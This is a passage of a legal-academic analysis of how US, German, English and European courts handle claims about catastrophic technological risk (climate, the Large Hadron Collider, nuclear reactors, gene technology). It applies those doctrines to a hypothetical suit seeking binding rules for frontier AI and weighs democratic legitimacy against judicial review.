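Judge Josephine Staton dissented, comparing the government to one that sees an asteroid approaching and shuts down the country's only defences. In her view, the Constitution "does not condone the Nation's willful destruction", and a judge could enforce that principle without working out the ideal level of environmental regulation. She thought even a temporary reprieve would be worthwhile because the damage would be irreversible. She compared the relief sought to court orders that had desegregated schools and reformed prisons.

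Staton's principle avoids the problem of choosing an optimal climate policy, but it requires someone to decide how much warming amounts to destroying the nation, and the majority observed that she had offered no measure. The majority added that if the Republic did dissolve, all citizens would suffer equally, so nobody would have the particular injury that standing requires. This result is uncomfortable because nobody would have standing over the end of the country, though the owner of a flooded house has standing however many other houses flood. The majority could reply that it was applying the rule to the right as Staton had defined it, and that a plaintiff can always plead damage to his own house instead.

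The majority's main holding seemed to leave room for a narrower request, and the plaintiffs then dropped the plan and asked only for a declaration that federal fossil fuel policy violated their rights (Oregon Encyclopedia, *Juliana v. United States*). The district court let them proceed, relying on a newer Supreme Court decision about redress. In May 2024 the appeals court ordered it to dismiss the case because the newer decision had not changed the law on forward-looking relief (University College Cork, *Juliana v US*). On 24 March 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Petition for Certiorari* (2025), a notice from Our Children's Trust, the organisation behind the lawsuit. The refusal ended the litigation but did not endorse the lower court's reasoning.

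Several of the young plaintiffs from *Juliana* brought a much narrower case in *Lighthiser v. Trump*, challenging three executive orders in which President Trump had declared an energy emergency and encouraged the use of fossil fuels. The Ninth Circuit (2026) ruled against them on 2 June in a non-precedential memorandum. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Defeats Youth in Climate Change Suit on Energy Policy* (2026) quotes the panel's view that the plaintiffs could "only speculate" that the orders caused the agency actions they feared. Law360's *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths’ Climate Change Suit* (2026) adds that the panel considered the relief beyond a court's constitutional powers. The breadth of the *Juliana* complaint had helped the plaintiffs on causation but hurt them on the remedy, while the narrower complaint failed on both.

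### A particle collider before two courts

The cases most purely about catastrophic risk from technology concern the Large Hadron Collider, which has so far harmed nobody. CERN, the European Organisation for Nuclear Research, operates the collider in a 27-kilometre tunnel near Geneva, where it smashes particles together at very high energies. Shortly before it started up in 2008, a few people went to court because they feared it would create a black hole or something else that would destroy the Earth.

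Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued American government agencies and CERN in Hawaii over the Large Hadron Collider. The US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), and Wagner appealed. He argued that the United States, which had supported the collider's construction, should have prepared an environmental impact statement. The Ninth Circuit disposed of the appeal in a three-page, nonprecedential decision, *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010).

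Wagner failed on every element of standing. Even a plaintiff who complains about a missing procedure must show a credible threat of harm, and Wagner had at most alleged that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences", which the court treated as speculative fear. The court also found that even if he had an injury, he could not connect it to the defendants. The United States was only an observer on CERN's council and had no control over the machine, so its failure to produce a report would not be the cause if the experiments destroyed the Earth. Nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so it was not a party, and a judgment against the United States would not have affected CERN's experiments.

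The judges called Wagner's fear speculative but did not otherwise assess the physics. Their other reasons would have defeated him even if the danger had been real and well documented, because he had sued a government that did not run the collider. *Sancho* is therefore only partly about far-fetched risks, and a plaintiff with much better scientific evidence could lose for the same reason.

A German woman had a better defendant in her own government, because Germany is a member state of CERN. She wanted it to act against the experiments. The administrative courts refused her interim relief in 2008, and on 18 February 2010 the German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) declared her complaint inadmissible because she had not sufficiently substantiated it. The news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes the court's finding that she could not give a "coherent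 account of how her fears would come about". The court also noted that scientists overwhelmingly saw no danger.

Under the court's reasoning, any claimant must set out an at least conceivable causal connection between the experiments and the feared disaster, even if that disaster is the destruction of the Earth. A general distrust of physical laws is not enough. Without this rule, anyone could stop any research project by imagining a terrible enough outcome, because even a tiny probability multiplied by the loss of everything gives a very large expected loss.

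This seems right, and it leaves room for other claims. A claimant has to explain how the disaster could happen and engage with the scientists who say it could not, but she does not have to prove that it will happen or even that it is likely. This claimant's task was hopeless because almost all of the scientists disagreed with her. The decision gives much less guidance for cases where the experts are divided.

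### Residual risk and evident failure in Germany

In December 1972 the German authorities granted a first partial construction permit for a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A fast breeder produces more fissile material, including plutonium, than it consumes. A neighbour challenged the permit, and the administrative court doubted whether the 1959 Atomic Energy Act could authorise such a reactor without a new decision by parliament. It referred the question to the German Federal Constitutional Court, whose answer in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) still governs how German courts think about technological risk.

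The court first considered whether parliament had decided enough itself. Under German constitutional law, parliament must make the essential decisions that affect fundamental rights and may not leave them to officials. Whether to use nuclear energy is such a decision, and parliament had made it in the 1959 Act. The Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in light of current science and technology. The neighbour's side objected that this wording was too vague, but the court thought the vagueness useful because it raised the required level of safety as knowledge advanced, without parliament having to amend the law each time.

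The court then asked how safe a reactor must be. It rejected absolute safety as a standard because a law that excluded every possible danger to life would prevent the state from licensing almost any technology. Parliament instead had to exclude harm as far as practical reason could judge. Every citizen has to accept the risk beyond that threshold, called residual risk (*Restrisiko*), as part of living in society. Rybski, who traces the concept through the court's later nuclear cases, calls it controversial but finds that the court has applied it consistently.

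For example, if engineers know that a cooling pump can fail and that a second pump would prevent an accident, the licensing authority must require the second pump. But if someone suggests that an unknown property of the coolant might one day disable both pumps, without any evidence that such a property exists, people living nearby have to accept that possibility.

The judges would not go further because nobody had much experience with fast breeders, and when uncertainty was unavoidable, the political responsibility lay first with parliament and the government. Courts should not replace the politicians' assessment with their own, because they had no legal standard for doing so. This reasoning is close to the second item on Brennan's list, but the German court reached it after hearing the case and examining the statute. The court added that the Constitution might oblige parliament to reconsider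 if new developments it could not have foreseen seriously undermined the basis of its decision. Politicians eventually did reconsider, and in 1991 the federal government abandoned the reactor, which had been built but never went into operation.

The duty to reconsider is difficult to apply because scientists rarely all change their minds at once. The mobile-phone decision of 28 February 2002 shows how the court rules while they still disagree. A resident near a transmission mast argued that the legal limits on electromagnetic radiation were too lax and that the state was failing in its duty to protect his health. *Erfolglose Beschwerde vor dem Bundesverfassungsgericht* (2002), published in the radiation and health newsletter Strahlentelex, reports the court's ruling that the state had no duty to tighten the limits without reliable scientific findings of harm.

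The method is review for evident failure, and a judge can apply it in stages without choosing between rival scientists:

1. The judge asks whether the state has taken any protective measures. If it has taken none, it may be in breach already. Germany had limits for masts.
2. The judge asks whether those measures are obviously unsuitable or wholly inadequate. A disagreement about whether they could be better is not enough.
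3. If the measures were acceptable when the state adopted them, the judge asks whether reliable new knowledge has made them plainly untenable. One alarming study does not do so, because somebody has to weigh it against all the others.
4. The judge checks that the authorities are following the research. Expert commissions may do the weighing, but the government cannot simply stop looking.

The court would not hold a trial on individual studies, because examining a few of them could not replace an overall assessment of the field. This restraint answers Judge Eicke's worry about the 297-page report quite well, but it disadvantages the claimant, because the government wins as long as the science is unsettled.

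Under this test, the government can keep winning for a long time. In a case published by the Bavarian state's legal database, Gesetze Bayern (2022), a claimant argued that almost twenty years of intensive research had overtaken the 2002 decision. In VGH München's *Standortbescheinigung für ortsfeste Mobilfunkanlage* (2023), the Bavarian higher administrative court still applied the same test and held that no reliable new science had made the limits, as revised in 2013, evidently untenable. The limits may have been safe all along, in which case the test worked. But a test this lenient would also produce many years of government victories if the harm were real and slow to appear, so the case law alone cannot show whether the limits are safe.

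Much therefore depends on the fourth stage. If nobody funds or collects the research, reliable findings may never appear, and a government could benefit from its own ignorance. Under this test, a claimant who argues that the authorities have no way to observe a danger has a better case than one who argues that they set a limit slightly too high.

### Policy choices in Strasbourg and London

The Strasbourg Court gives governments similar room through the margin of appreciation. An influential early case is *Powell and Rayner v. the United Kingdom* (1990), in which two people who lived near Heathrow complained about aircraft noise and about a statute that prevented them from suing over it. The Court said it should not substitute its own view of the best policy in this "difficult social and technical sphere". It noted that the government had taken steps to limit the noise, and found that the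 applicants had no arguable claim under Article 8.

*Hatton and Others* (2003) was a closer case. In 1993 the British government had replaced a limit on the number of night flights at Heathrow with a points quota that noisier aircraft used up faster. Airlines could fly more often if they used quieter planes, and residents said early-morning noise had got worse. A chamber of seven judges found a violation of Article 8 in 2001, partly because the government had not researched the economic value of night flights or their effect on sleep thoroughly enough. The Grand Chamber reversed that finding by twelve votes to five.

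The Grand Chamber reviewed the substance of the policy with considerable deference, and reviewed the procedure to see whether the government had investigated properly and taken account of the people affected. It did not require the government to have complete data on every aspect of the problem before acting. The government had monitored the noise and consulted the public, and house prices had not fallen, so residents could move without losing money. That last argument applies to noise in a particular district but not to a danger that nobody can escape by moving.

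In a part of the judgment that receives less attention, the Grand Chamber found by sixteen votes to one that the United Kingdom had violated Article 13, the right to an effective remedy. English courts at the time could ask only whether the night-flight policy was unlawful, irrational or manifestly unreasonable, not whether the increase in flights was a justified limit on the residents' private lives. The Court therefore objected that British judges had deferred too much to ministers, even though it had deferred to those ministers itself. A government that quotes *Hatton* to persuade a national court to keep out of a technical dispute is leaving out the Article 13 finding.

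In *Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000), people living near the Beznau II nuclear power plant objected when its operator applied for a new licence. They submitted expert evidence that the plant had serious defects, but the Swiss government decided on the licence itself and no court could review the decision. The Grand Chamber ruled against the applicants without reaching Article 8. By twelve votes to five, it left nuclear policy to each state and held that Article 6 gave the applicants no right to a court, because they had not shown a personal danger that was "not only serious but also specific and, above all, imminent".

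The requirement of imminence suits some dangers better than others. A leaking chemical tank becomes more dangerous over days or weeks, so its neighbours may have time to go to court, but a reactor accident remains improbable on any given day until it happens. In *Balmer-Schafroth*, the earlier Swiss nuclear case, Judge Louis-Edmond Pettiti asked in his dissent whether local people had to be irradiated before they could sue. The majority did not really answer him. But the holding concerns only access to a court under Article 6, and it does not imply that a state may leave nuclear power unregulated. Switzerland had a licensing system and safety inspectors, and the Court was considering who should make the final decision within that system.

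In England, anyone who wants judicial review must first get the court's permission by showing an arguable case. In *Plan B Earth v Prime Minister* (2021), a charity and several young people argued that the government's failure to take effective measures against climate change violated their rights to life and to private life. Mr Justice Bourne refused permission after a hearing, and the Court of Appeal also refused it in 2022.

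Bourne relied partly on the lack of legal authority and partly on the limits of judicial competence. The claimants could not point to a Strasbourg judgment that supported them, and English judges are reluctant to extend Convention rights further than Strasbourg has. The government also already had a framework, made up of the Climate Change Act 2008 and the policies under it. A judge would have had to assess a mass of economic and social policy to find that whole framework inadequate, and courts are poorly equipped to do so. Since *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the objection about authority has lost most of its force in climate cases, but the objection about competence has not. A country with a climate statute, a carbon budget and an independent adviser is in a stronger position than Switzerland was, so an English judge could follow the Strasbourg judgment and still refuse permission.

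### The court that stopped an insulin plant

In all these cases judicial restraint favoured the government or the operator, but on 6 November 1989 a German court used one of the same arguments to reach the opposite result. The chemical company Hoechst was building a plant in Hesse to make human insulin for diabetics from genetically modified bacteria, and a group of citizens sued to stop it. The Administrative Court of Hesse (VGH Kassel) ordered an immediate halt. According to the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*, it ruled that nobody could build or operate such plants until parliament specifically allowed the use of gene technology.

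The court relied on *Kalkar*, which required parliament to make the essential decisions about a technology that may endanger life and health. Parliament had done so for nuclear energy in 1959, but it had passed no statute on gene technology. Hoechst had followed the ordinary licensing procedure for industrial plants, and a paper of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, shows that this procedure had little to do with genes. The only substantial rule on gene technology then in force was a change to an emissions ordinance, effective from September 1988, which gave the public a say in the licensing of such plants. The authorities had since opened three licensing procedures under it. The Hesse judges held that this could not replace a decision by parliament on whether Germany wanted the technology at all.

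Most German public lawyers who commented on the ruling rejected it, mainly because they thought it reversed a basic rule of liberal constitutions. Under that rule, a citizen or a company may do whatever the law does not forbid, and the state needs a statute before it can interfere. The requirement of a statute protects private freedom against the state, but the Hesse court used the lack of a statute to take away a company's freedom. By that reasoning, every new technology would be illegal until parliament approved it.

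Critics also thought that the court had misread *Kalkar*, which concerned how much parliament could leave to officials once it had legislated. Nothing in that judgment requires private activity to stop if parliament has not legislated. They argued that if parliament's silence did violate the constitution, the Federal Constitutional Court should have ruled on that, not a regional court in interim proceedings. The general emissions law also required operators to prevent harm to their neighbours, so the plant was already regulated.

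These are strong objections, particularly the one about freedom, but critics tended to overlook a merit of the ruling. The judges said that parliament had to decide how safe an insulin plant should be, and they made the company, instead of the neighbours, bear the burden of parliament's delay. On the question of who sets the level of risk, this respects the legislature more than an order that set a specific limit would. However, when a court stops an industry, even temporarily, it makes a large decision about risk itself, and in this case the decision delayed the local production of a medicine.

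Parliament passed the Gene Technology Act in 1990, which set safety levels for laboratories and plants and created a licensing system. The government was already working on a bill when the court ruled, but the ruling probably made the matter more urgent, since no company could rely on a permit until the law changed. The decision has remained isolated, partly because the Act made the question moot before a higher court could answer it.

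### The AI claim at each filter

An association that wanted a declaration about the lack of binding rules for frontier AI would do worst in the United States. Under *Juliana*, a declaration alone would not count as redress. If the association asked for a full regulatory programme instead, it would be asking for more than a court has the power to order. If it complained only of inaction, its causation argument would also be weaker than that of the *Juliana* plaintiffs, who could point to thousands of leases and permits. The court might never reach the political question doctrine. If it did, it would ask for a standard for deciding how much AI risk is unconstitutional, and *Rucho* suggests that a general appeal to safety would not be enough. The case would most likely fail on redressability, however serious the judge thought the danger was.

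The point about control in *Sancho* applies more strongly in Europe. Companies in the United States and China develop many of the most capable AI systems, and a small European state could say that it controls them no more than the US government controlled CERN. This is a fair defence against a demand that it prevent a dangerous system from being built, but a weaker one against a demand that it regulate what companies offer or operate within its territory. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights also rejected the argument that one country's contribution is too small to matter, although Switzerland did control its own emissions.

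In Germany the association would first have to explain coherently how the harm could come about. For an AI-assisted biological attack, it could describe each step from a system's advice to the release of a pathogen, and experts could say which steps are realistic. Loss of control involves more steps, and each is more disputed. The association would have to set out a mechanism and answer the sceptics, because under the 2010 decision the size of the disaster does not make up for a missing explanation. With competent advice it would probably meet this requirement, since serious researchers disagree about these dangers, whereas physicists almost unanimously considered the collider safe.

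Review for evident failure would then depend on whether the state had done anything. Against a state with no measures at all, the association would have a much stronger case than the neighbours of phone masts, who were only asking for stricter limits. It could also argue that residual risk means the risk left after licensing, so a government without a licensing system cannot invoke it. But Germany is bound by the European Union's AI Act, which imposes duties on the developers of the largest general-purpose models. The claim would therefore probably fail there at the second stage, since a judge would not call the Act obviously unsuitable while experts still argue about what would be suitable. The test gives a cautious minister a reason to pass a weak law, because a government that has done a little passes much more easily than one that has done nothing.

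Before the Strasbourg Court, the most likely obstacle is victim status, because the rule that let the Swiss association sue was made for climate change. *Athanassoglou* is a further obstacle because it requires a serious, specific and imminent danger. A danger from future AI systems may be serious, but it is hard to show that it is specific to an association's members, and harder to show that it is imminent. If the Court reached the merits, it would follow *Powell and Rayner* and *Hatton* and leave the choice of rules to the state. The procedural part of *Hatton* would help applicants more, since a government that had never investigated the risk could hardly claim to have weighed it.

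An English judge would probably refuse permission, but for somewhat different reasons than in *Plan B Earth*. No Strasbourg judgment requires a state to regulate frontier AI, so the lack of authority would matter here, though it no longer matters much for climate change. The government would have more trouble with its other argument, that a framework already exists, because AI has no equivalent of the Climate Change Act. It would have to rely on general laws about biological weapons, computer misuse and product safety, and the judge would have to decide whether laws written for other purposes amount to a framework. That question is narrower than whether a national climate policy is adequate, and a judge could answer it by reading statutes.

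Only the Hesse court's reasoning would go further than the association wants. The association has asked only for a declaration, but under that reasoning frontier AI would be unlawful until parliament approved it. The objection about private freedom would also be stronger than it was in 1989. The judges in Kassel stopped one plant before it opened, whereas a court applying their rule to AI would have to decide which systems already in daily use should be switched off.

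## Democratic legitimacy and the choice of acceptable risk

German, English and Strasbourg judges have all held that elected politicians should decide how much risk a society accepts from a technology, usually with little explanation. A petrol tax illustrates the reason. Economists can estimate what the tax would cost a commuter in a mountain village, and doctors can estimate how many older people die in heatwaves. Neither can determine whether the commuter should pay, because that depends on how people weigh a certain cost today against an uncertain benefit later, and they can disagree about this even when they agree on every figure.

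### Why voters should choose

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, gave the best-known version of the democratic objection. He writes about disputed rights such as abortion and same-sex marriage, but his argument carries over to risk:

1. How much risk to accept, at what cost and to whom, is a choice between values, which evidence can inform but cannot settle.
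2. Citizens disagree about it in good faith, including citizens who take rights seriously.
3. When equals disagree about a rule that will bind them all, each has a claim to an equal say in making it.
4. An elected legislature comes reasonably close to giving them that say, and a court does not.

Waldron imagines a citizen on the losing side who asks why these particular people should decide, and why a bare majority of them is enough. A legislator can reply that the citizen had the same vote as everyone else in choosing the legislators, and that majority voting gives each opinion equal weight without favouring any outcome in advance. Both questions are harder for judges to answer. Elected politicians may have appointed them, but voters cannot remove them. Judges also settle their disagreements by majority vote, but they represent nobody and so cannot claim an equal vote on anyone's behalf.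 Waldron points out that defending this practice as a way of reaching the right answer would favour a parliament of several hundred. If each voter is right more often than not, a majority is more reliable than a single voter, and larger groups are more reliable still.

Two British critics of *KlimaSeniorinnen* apply similar reasoning to climate policy. Six weeks after the judgment, Jonathan Sumption, a former justice of the UK Supreme Court, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Court had in effect legislated, because nothing in the Convention's text supports its detailed list of what states must do (*The European Court of Human Rights and climate change*, 2024). He also argued that because voters in several European countries have turned against climate measures, governments have to bring people with them and may need to compromise, and an external court cannot do that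 for them.

Richard Ekins, a law professor at Oxford, argues in *Strasbourg's absurd climate ruling will see environmental policy annexed by the courts* (2024) that nobody can separate climate policy from the rest of social and economic policy. He therefore rejects the defence that the Court only told states to act and left them free to decide how. In his view, a judge who may ask whether a state is doing enough about emissions can question its decisions in almost every field, including its priorities and the pace of change. Strasbourg's later rulings have been more cautious than he predicted, but he was also worried about national courts, where the evidence is still coming in.

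Caroline Johnson, a Conservative MP on the committee, made a better point than either of them when she said that Switzerland could protect older women by installing air conditioning, pressing larger emitters to act, or cutting its own emissions, and that the last would probably help them least because the country is so small. Jessica Simor, a barrister who had acted in the case, answered that the applicants had complained about emissions, so the Court had to decide on those. That is how litigation works, but her answer largely concedes the point, because it means that the claimants chose which kind of protection the judges would consider. Reich (2024), in *KlimaSeniorinnen and the Choice Between Imperfect Options*, agrees that local measures, such as home visits by medical staff during heatwaves, would do more for the individual applicants than the cuts they asked for. Simor also gave a stronger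 answer, which was that if every country reasoned as Johnson did, none would cut its emissions, and any that did would bear the burden for those that did not.

People who cite Waldron's argument often leave out its limits. He assumes a society with working democratic institutions and courts, a general commitment to rights, and honest disagreement about what those rights require, and he accepts that the argument may fail where one of these is missing. He objects to courts that can refuse to apply a statute, not to courts that can only declare it incompatible with a right, and he leaves aside the review of executive decisions. The declaration that the AI association wants is closer to the kind of review he tolerates. It is still not entirely harmless on his view, because he concedes that a legislature is always somewhat at the mercy of what courts say publicly about rights.

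### Rights as limits on majorities

Defenders of the judgment usually build on its statement that democracy is more than the will of the majority. They argue that somebody has to decide whether a majority has overridden people's rights, and that a court is independent of the majority, so a judge who finds a violation is part of the democratic system. Charlotte Blattner argues this in Verfassungsblog's *Separation of Powers and KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), and Marko Bošnjak, a former president of the Strasbourg Court, takes the same view in *Climate Change*. O'Leary (2026), who presided over the Grand Chamber in the case, also says the judges' role complements that of democratic decision-makers.

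The reply is convincing when everyone knows what the right requires. No parliament may authorise torture, for example, however large the majority. The reply is much less convincing when people disagree about what the right requires. Article 8 does not specify whether Switzerland should have cut its emissions by 20% or 40%, and many Swiss people who oppose a higher fuel tax presumably also value private and family life. As Waldron argues, a bill of rights gives people a text to argue over without settling their disagreement.

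Blattner adds that Switzerland agreed to this supervision when it ratified the Convention in 1974. She thinks the supervision matters particularly there because Article 190 of the Swiss constitution limits the courts' power to review federal statutes. But Article 190 is also a constitutional choice to give parliament and the voters the last word over Swiss judges, so a critic can fairly say that the Strasbourg court is doing what the Swiss decided their own courts should not do. Ratification is a good legal answer to this objection because it shows that Switzerland accepted the Court's jurisdiction, but it does not show that anyone in 1974 agreed to a particular level of climate protection.

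Richard Fallon, an American constitutional lawyer, offered a more modest defence of courts in reply to Waldron. *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review* (Fallon 2008) argues that courts and legislatures should both be able to veto a law that might reasonably be thought to violate a fundamental right, so that people have two protections instead of one. Fallon does not claim that judges define rights better than legislators. His argument works well against a law that interferes with people, because a veto leaves them alone. It gives claimants against state inaction very little, because there is no law to veto. They want a court to make the state act, and a second veto makes it harder for the state to act. The rules they want may also restrict someone else's rights, as Hoechst found when the Hesse court stopped its insulin plant.

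### Asking the government for its reasons

Christina Eckes, a professor of European law in Amsterdam, has written the most sustained defence of the courts, *Tackling the Climate Crisis with Counter-majoritarian Instruments* (2021). She starts from the idea that a government owes people a justification when its policy interferes with their rights. Voters cannot hold ministers to account unless they know the ministers' reasons. A court can demand those reasons and check that the government acted reasonably without choosing the policy itself.

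Her Irish example shows how this can work. An Irish statute required the government to draw up a plan for reducing emissions. The plan promised deep cuts by 2050 but let emissions rise first, and the government said it could not yet know all the later steps. In 2020 the Irish Supreme Court held that the plan was not specific enough, partly because the public must be able to judge whether a policy is realistic. The government had to write a better plan, but the judges did not tell it which sectors should make the cuts. Norway's Supreme Court made a similar distinction in its case about oil licences in the Barents Sea. According to Eckes, Nedevska and Setzer in *Separation of Powers*, it said that courts need less restraint when they review procedure than when they review how politicians have balanced competing interests.

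The duty to give reasons is the best reply to Waldron because it relies on something he also values, the ability of citizens to judge their representatives. It is harder to apply when a judge thinks the government's reason is a bad one. The Swiss government's 2009 assessment had supported deeper emissions cuts than Swiss law went on to require. According to Blattner, the government decided against a deeper cut because it might burden the economy too much. Blattner treats this as evidence of short-term thinking, and she may be right. But it is also an openly stated choice between cost and risk, which Waldron would leave to politics. A judge who rejects that choice has weighed the economy against the climate and reached a different answer, so the duty stays procedural only if judges accept some reasons they dislike.

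In the Dutch *Urgenda* case, judicial review of the government's reasons led to a numerical target. The state had admitted that postponing emissions cuts would make them costlier and riskier, but said little more about catching up than that there were "certainly possibilities". The Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25% by 2020. Eckes defends the figure as only the minimum that the government had itself repeatedly accepted as necessary. This is a good defence in that case, but it depends on the government having already admitted what the minimum is. She also observes that delay leaves fewer reasonable options, so a court-enforced minimum determines more of the policy each year.

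Eckes (2025) goes further in *Strengthening democracy beyond majoritarianism*, arguing that *KlimaSeniorinnen* improves national democracy by giving associations better access to courts and by requiring each state to calculate its fair share of the remaining carbon budget. *"It's the democracy, stupid!" in defence of KlimaSeniorinnen* (2025) presents the ruling as highly deferential to national politics. The calculation would inform voters, but a fair share depends on a principle of fairness, and dividing the budget by population gives a very different figure from dividing it by wealth or past emissions. The democratic objection has little force if a court accepts any principle that a government states openly, but it applies in full if the court picks the principle itself. Eckes also reads more into the judgment than it clearly contains, since the Court has yet to rule on what share is fair.

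Reich finds that the judgment reaffirms "the prerogative of politics", because the Court refused to prescribe measures. He is less comfortable with how the Court arrived at the aims. Simor told the committee that Switzerland had accepted its international climate obligations, and that the Court was therefore only holding it to its own promises. Reich objects, as Judge Eicke did, that the Paris Agreement deliberately let each state set its own targets, so Switzerland had promised less than the Court enforced.

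Eckes also suggests that democracy and the separation of powers would matter less if the planet became uninhabitable, but she insists that democratic legitimacy remains relevant even under an existential threat. This qualification is necessary because, without it, the argument would justify rule by experts or by emergency decree as easily as rule by judges. People who think AI could kill everyone may find the unqualified argument tempting, but they should resist it.

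### People without a vote

A citizen who loses a vote has some reason to accept the result because she took part. Future generations, on whom the Strasbourg majority relied, did not take part, and neither did children or foreigners. Eckes points out that the people who would have to change their behaviour, such as adult consumers and industry, are well represented in politics, while those most affected by warming are not. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court observed in its 2021 climate ruling that short intervals between elections make it hard to pursue long-term ecological interests. On this view, the voting majority is partly deciding for other people, so its decision has less authority than Waldron supposes.

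This is a gap in Waldron's argument, but it does not by itself justify judicial control. Nearly every large public decision affects people who have no vote. Public debt and pensions burden the next generation, and trade policy affects foreigners. If that were enough to justify control by courts, elections would decide very little. Courts do not represent the unborn either, since the unborn did not choose the judges. Courts are more useful here only because they have no election to win, and a parliamentary committee for future generations might do the job as well.

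The argument also fits *KlimaSeniorinnen* badly. The women in the association were adults who could vote in Swiss elections and referendums, while the young applicants in *Duarte Agostinho* lost. Much of the justification for review in *KlimaSeniorinnen* therefore rested on people without a political voice, even though voters brought the case.

Eckes avoids this problem with another argument in *Multilayered Non-Majoritarianism*, which treats climate litigation as an outlet for people whom parliament underrepresents, in a dispute too deep for discussion to resolve. Waldron had already answered a version of this argument. Litigation, he argued, is one way of taking part in politics, but people tend to choose it when they want their opinions to count for more than they would in an election. A climate campaigner who goes to court after losing an election is in the same position as an oil company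 that does so, except that the oil company usually has more money.

### What the Swiss decided in 2021 and 2023

Swiss voters can force a referendum on a new federal statute by collecting 50,000 signatures. Opponents of a revised CO2 Act did this, and on 13 June 2021 about 51.6% of voters rejected the Act. It would have raised charges on fossil fuels and introduced a levy on air tickets to halve emissions from their 1990 level by 2030. On 18 June 2023 about 59% accepted a different law, the Climate and Innovation Act, which set the goal of net zero emissions by 2050 and offered subsidies instead of new taxes.

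Sumption told the committee that the Court had effectively treated the Swiss electorate's rejection of the first of these laws as a violation. He misdated the vote to 2020. He concluded that Switzerland would have to find a way to override its people, if necessary by changing its constitution so that they could not vote such measures down. Judge Eicke had made a milder complaint about the same vote. Nikki Reisch of the Center for International Environmental Law replied, much as the Court had, that the vote concerned particular measures and did not remove the state's duty.

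Reisch is right about the ballot. Voters could say only yes or no to a whole package, so someone who wanted a 2030 target but disliked the levy on flights could not say so. The "no" vote kept the package from becoming law, but voters were never asked whether Switzerland should have no targets from 2025 to 2030. Sumption's constitutional prediction was also wrong. In March 2024, before the Strasbourg judgment, the Swiss parliament adopted another CO2 Act covering the years to 2030, without the new charges, and no referendum followed. Whether or not its target was ambitious enough, parliament adopted it through ordinary politics, without anyone being overridden.

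In 2023, voters accepted a distant goal and a law that imposed no new taxes, so it is too simple to say that the Court was only enforcing a goal they had chosen. Together, the two votes suggest that a majority wanted net zero but did not want to pay for it through those particular charges. Politicians regularly deal with such combinations of preferences, and judges have no special insight into them.

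Even if the Swiss had voted directly, after a full debate, to have no emissions target before 2031, another Swiss case suggests that the vote would not have settled the rights claim. In April 1990 the men of the small canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden voted against letting women vote in cantonal affairs. That November the Swiss Federal Supreme Court held that women had the right anyway, relying on an equality clause that voters across the country had added to the federal constitution in 1981. Few people now think the court should have deferred to the men's vote.

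But the suffrage case was easier in two ways. The right was precise, because a woman either has a vote or does not, whereas the climate claimants relied on a right whose content is uncertain. The people who lost the suffrage referendum had also been excluded from it, while the climate claimants could vote. A referendum cannot cancel a right, but where a right leaves several options open, a clear vote for one of them is a strong reason for a court to accept it. The 2021 vote did not clearly choose such an option. If it had, the Court's answer that a state is responsible however it makes its laws would still have been legally correct, but much harder to defend on democratic grounds.

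### Inaction that nobody chose

The democratic objection assumes that voters or their representatives have made a choice. A legislature can choose inaction by debating a proposal and voting it down. Inaction can also happen by default, because no government introduces a bill or a ministry waits for others to move. Waldron's losing citizen can at least learn who outvoted her, but if parliament has never voted, nobody has. The companies then decide how much risk to take, subject to whatever general laws apply, and a judge who intervenes displaces their decision more than the voters'.

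The European Union is the furthest from inaction by default. The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted the AI Act in 2024 after about three years of debate, and it imposes duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models. In July 2026, EU legislators amended the Act to postpone its rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay was itself a legislative choice, and it doesn't cover the rules the AI association cares about. The democratic objection would therefore apply with nearly full force if a court ordered the EU to move faster.

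In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and published his reasons. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. New York has since enacted a comparable law, the RAISE Act. The veto left California without binding rules for a year, but an elected official chose that inaction and had to defend it.

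The position is less clear at the federal level. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote concerned who may regulate AI, not how much risk is acceptable. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Congress did not vote on the accord, and the president is the only signatory voters can remove. The accord shows that the government has considered the risk, but it is much weaker evidence that the country's representatives have accepted the remaining risk.

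The United Kingdom is closest to inaction by default. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for new laws, ministers said they would seek to establish legislation for developers of the most powerful AI models. By September 2026 they had introduced no such bill, so the House of Commons has never voted on whether the country should have binding rules for frontier AI. A policy of waiting is hard to vote against because it has no text and no date, although ministers could truthfully say that waiting is their policy and that Parliament can question them about it.

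The Human Rights Act 1998, which lets people rely on Convention rights in British courts, says that a failure to put legislation before Parliament is not an act they can challenge under it. Parliament has therefore decided that judges should not use the Act to fault its failure to legislate, even though it has never decided how much AI risk to accept. A democrat has to respect this choice too. It makes the objection stronger in a British court than the absence of legislation alone would suggest, though it does not bind the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

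Surveys suggest that the public wants more regulation of AI. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 58% of American adults worried more that their government would regulate AI too little than too much, as did 56% of the AI experts it surveyed. In Britain, a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 72% of people would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulation governed it, up from 62% about two years earlier. These figures weaken any claim that inaction reflects what most people want. They do not show whether people had binding rules for frontier systems in mind, or how much they would pay for safety. Swiss voters, for example, supported climate protection in general and then rejected the charges.

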